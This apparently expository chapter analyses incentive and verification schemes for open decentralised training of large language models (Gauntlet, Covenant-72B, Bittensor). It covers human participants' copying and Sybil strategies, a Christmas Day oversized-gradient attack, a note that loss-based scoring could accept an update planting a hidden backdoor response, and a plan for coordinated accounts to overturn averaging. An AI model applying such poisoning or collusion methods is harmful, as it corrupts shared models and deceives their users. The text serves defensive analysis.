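Only the sign of each entry affects the score, because the real training step also moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down. For example, if the loss is ½(x² + y²) and the model is at (3, 1), the loss starts at 5. With β = 0.1, an honest message has two positive entries and moves the model to (2.9, 0.9), for a score of 0.39. Getting the second sign wrong lowers the score to 0.19, and reversing both signs gives −0.41. Tripling the honest gradient still gives 0.39, and it doesn't increase the sender's influence because Gauntlet rescales every message to the same length before averaging.

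A participant's score varies a lot from round to round even if its method never changes, and the validators in this run could compare only five participants per round. Lidin and colleagues found that rankings were steadier than scores, so Gauntlet ranks the five and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

Gauntlet checks a message against fresh data, whereas the earlier payment rules for noise and effort compare it with the other messages. The validator therefore needs clean data, which hospitals or competing firms might not provide. Clean data is easy to get here because everyone trains on public web text.

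### Copies, zeros and stragglers

Participants can easily copy a public upload, and a copied gradient lowers the loss as much as the original. To detect copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text to train on. A model usually improves slightly more on text it has just trained on than on other text, so the validator scores each update on both. It keeps a running average of the results, counting +1 when the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 when it helps less. A participant whose updates help more on the assigned text 75% of the time averages about 0.5. Someone who copies an update made from another participant's text gets +1 only about half the time, so their average stays near zero.

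The participant's final score is this average times its OpenSkill rating. Sending zeros could earn more than honest work under the rewards for closeness, but here it leaves the loss on both texts unchanged, so the average and the score decay to zero.

Checks that need less computation cover more participants. A late, missing or malformed upload multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row leave 24% of it. Participants also send two parameter values from each block of the model. Every round moves every parameter by one fixed step, so dividing the average gap between these values and the validator's by the step size gives roughly the number of rounds the participant is behind. Being more than three rounds behind counts as a failure.

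### From score to pay

The validator subtracts the lowest final score from everyone's, squares the differences and pays participants in proportion to the squares. If four participants score 10, 8, 0 and −2, the differences are 12, 10, 2 and 0, and the shares are 58%, 40%, 2% and 0%. The participant who scored 0, perhaps a copier, still earns a little because another participant scored lower.

Squaring the scores is meant to discourage people from holding many identities. If scores grow in proportion to computing power, a person with ten GPUs earns 100 units with one identity and 10 units with ten. But if the score grows like k^p with computing power k, then n identities with k/n each together earn n^(1−2p) times as much as a single identity with k, as long as the group is a small part of the network. Splitting earns more whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.25, ten identities earn about 3.2 times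 as much as one.

Diminishing returns of this kind are plausible, since a larger batch only reduces noise, and eventually little noise remains. Ranking discourages splitting work across several identities, because a slightly better update can still win most comparisons. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a participant that processed 800,000 tokens (word fragments) per round clearly outranked one that processed 400,000. They did not simulate one person with several identities.

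The test for copying has a related gap. One person with five identities receives five portions of text, and can train a single update on all five and submit it five times with small variations. Each copy has trained on its identity's assigned text, though its advantage there is smaller than usual. The running average records only which side won, not by how much, so the five identities can share one computation, and squaring does not discourage this.

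*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes another design, which requires a deposit for each identity. The paper has a theorem that splitting into several identities is never profitable if the deposit is at least as large as the basic reward. The proof counts the whole deposit as a cost, whereas the paper's theorem on resubmitted updates counts only the interest on it. Only the interest is a cost if participants get their deposits back. In that case, with a basic reward of 1 and a cost of 0.06 per identity for interest and registration, nine extra identities bring in 9 and cost 0.54.

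Pay also has to depend on the quality of the update. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) reports a test on MNIST with 30 participants, five of whom sent zeros, random noise or old gradients. One payment scheme checked only whether an update's score passed a fixed threshold, which allows a cryptographic proof to keep the score secret. Late in training, random noise passed and earned as much as honest work, but it earned less than honest work when payments rose with the score.

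### From 1.2 billion parameters to 72 billion

The first run lasted 20,000 rounds, and each round averaged the messages of the 15 highest-scoring participants. About 200 GPUs took part, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*. Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with one they trained conventionally for the same number of rounds. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, and they were within half a point of each other on two other tests.

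The comparison is per round, and the two runs may have processed different amounts of data. The conventional model saw 120 billion tokens and the public one an estimated 100 to 200 billion, so the public run may have needed more data to reach the same quality. Its loss fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of training. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants processed extra data or tuned their settings for an immediate fall in loss. Gauntlet pays equally for either, although the settings that lower the loss fastest in one round may not be best for the whole run.

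The same team, now called Covenant AI, then trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The team expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Participants trained on their own for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, before sending the total change in their model. Communication then took about 70 seconds.

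Compression made these runs possible over ordinary internet connections. Each participant divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits per block instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The participant stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's update.

On average, 24.4 participants were active, and 16.9 out of a maximum of 20 contributed to each update. The table compares the result with two earlier internet runs that admitted only approved participants, and with two models trained in data centres. MMLU tests academic knowledge.

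| Model | Who could join | Parameters | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | one organisation | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 82.9% | 65.5% |
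| LLaMA-2-70B | one organisation | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 84.3% | 65.6% |

The model's lead on MMLU comes from the last 1.3% of training, which used selected instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase it scored 62.5%, below both data-centre models. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024. Still, training a model with 72 billion parameters is a much harder test of open participation than training the small networks in most papers on Byzantine training. We can't tell from the run how well Gauntlet resists attack, because nobody knows how many participants tried to attack it.

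### How participants gamed it

Learn Bittensor lists copied uploads and participants who earned a high score, switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards based on that score. The most damaging attack came on a Christmas Day, when someone disrupted the whole subnet by sending gradients with very large values. Developers needed 48 hours to fix it. Blanchard and colleagues described this attack on a plain average in 2017. Lidin and colleagues' 2025 paper still lists a single oversized message as a risk, because it does its damage before the sender's score can fall. They address this by rescaling messages, and the 72-billion-parameter run scales them relative to the median length.

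Paying participants also caused problems. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, the team found that participants in the large run had little room to improve their methods once they had paid for the hardware. Covenant AI then started contests called Crusades, and participants "broke" the first version within a day. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that the subnet destroyed half of the participants' pay during the large run and 95% of it during the contests, when one winner received the rest. If the team detected cheating, it destroyed all of the pay.

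People outside the training run could also affect the value of the pay. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it and suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. For a participant earning 28 TAO a day, the top rate Learn Bittensor gives for an earlier period, that would have cut daily income by about $1,500. The payment theorems assume that the designer knows what a unit of error is worth in money, but here that value can change by 15% in two hours. Steeves, who is also an author of the 2025 Gauntlet paper, denied suspending the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, but did not answer the charge that he controlled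 the network.

Even before the dispute, Gauntlet was less decentralised than its open membership suggests, because the validator with the largest stake (the most TAO at risk) published the list of participants whose messages everyone should average. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from all the network's active subnets and found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance was only a weak predictor.

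Subnet 3 has since changed its method. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, a 10-billion-parameter model, came out of a 70-day contest between June and August 2026. Participants trained challengers from the current best model, and a challenger replaced it only if it lowered the loss by a statistically robust margin. Of 2,163 challengers, 203 succeeded. This design does not average messages, so a bad update cannot enter the model unless it passes the test. The drawback is that the other 1,960 challengers contributed nothing to the model.

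### Checking the work, or the people

A validator can also check that a participant did the computation. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bittensor system in which validators rerun part of a participant's training without warning. An earlier contest on the same subnet paid only the winner, which encouraged participants to hoard good models. In IOTA, participants cooperate on one model, and each holds some of its layers.

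Random checks deter faking only if there is a penalty for getting caught. If faking a round saves a participant an amount c, and the validator reruns 5% of rounds, the fine has to exceed 20c to make faking unprofitable. A participant that can abandon its account and open another loses only its deposit and its reputation, so the deposit has to be large.

Lidin and colleagues object that checks of this kind require everyone to perform a prescribed computation, while Gauntlet lets participants do better than the baseline, for example by using more data. The objection is fair, and the fast start of the first run supports it. But a test based on loss accepts any update that lowers the loss, so an update that also planted a hidden response in a language model could score well. Baruch and colleagues planted such a response in an image classifier. Rerunning the training would expose such an update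 if the validator knew which data the participant should have used.

When each participant holds only some of a model's layers, a validator has no whole update from any of them to score. *SENTINEL* (2026) keeps running averages of the numbers that participants pass to one another and flags any that stray too far from those averages. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. The paper treats this as acceptable because strong attacks do the most harm, although the effects of weak ones can add up over a long run.

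INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect, and Psyche Consilience, from Nous Research's Psyche network, avoided much of the problem by approving participants in advance. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 sites with 112 GPUs in total. Approval does not stop a participant from cheating, but it makes it hard to return under a new name. Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantees for training with momentum require participants to keep the same identity.

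### Which guarantees carry over

These runs satisfy the assumption of identical data better than any other. The system gives participants random portions of one public dataset, so honest participants' gradients differ mainly through sampling noise, and the error floor from differing data should be close to zero. Gauntlet's validator also has its own data and could in principle find the useful updates even if most participants were malicious, so the 50% breakdown point does not strictly apply. In practice, though, it tests only a few participants per round and averages in messages from others that it has not tested recently.

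The convergence rates do not carry over to these runs. A language model's loss is not convex, so the formulas with μ do not bound how far training ends from the best model. The results for non-convex losses bound only the size of the gradient, and they assume steps of plain SGD or its momentum variants. Covenant-72B took its 30 local steps with AdamW, which gives every parameter its own step size. The first run kept only the signs of the averaged message. None of the robust convergence theorems described earlier covers either method, and neither Gauntlet paper proves such a theorem.

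After thirty local steps, a participant's message is no longer an unbiased gradient, even if the participant is honest. On a parabola with γμ = 0.01, thirty local steps shrink the distance to the minimum by 26%, whereas thirty times the first gradient step would shrink it by 30%. If all participants have the same parabola, this affects only the speed of training, but the convergence proofs do not automatically cover it. Local steps do have an advantage, because a message built from 5,760 text sequences contains much less noise for an attacker to hide in.

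Compression is a bigger obstacle for robust rules. Each participant in the 72-billion-parameter run sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries, and each chose which ones to send. When fewer than half of the participants send a given entry, its coordinate-wise median is zero. If 17 participants chose independently, the median would be zero for almost every entry, and training with it would hardly change the model. Real choices overlap more, because some entries are large for everyone, but nobody has reported how much. The trimmed mean has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

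Covenant-72B used a scaled average instead. With messages of equal length, one attacker among 17 can shift the average by at most 2/17 of that length, so a single message can no longer take over. But four attackers working together could cancel the other 13 messages if those hardly overlapped, because their sum would be only about √13, or 3.6, times as long as one message. The attackers' scores would then collapse, but only after the validator had tested them.

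The set of participants changed throughout the Covenant-72B run, and at least 70 different accounts contributed. When fewer participants joined than expected, the team lengthened the training schedule to reach its token target. Gauntlet's ratings depend on participants staying, as do local momentum and running totals. An attacker who can open a new account whenever an old one loses its rating removes part of the record that a method needs to avoid an error floor.

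The incentive theorems have the same problem, because they consider only one cheater at a time, and a person with ten accounts counts as ten participants who can cheat together. Lidin and colleagues call the 70 accounts a lower limit on the number of participants, since accounts can change hands, but that is right only if nobody held more than one. Every bound that contains b/N also counts accounts. With 17 contributors, nine accounts are a majority, and one owner of 72 GPUs could run all nine honestly for weeks to build up their ratings and then attack.
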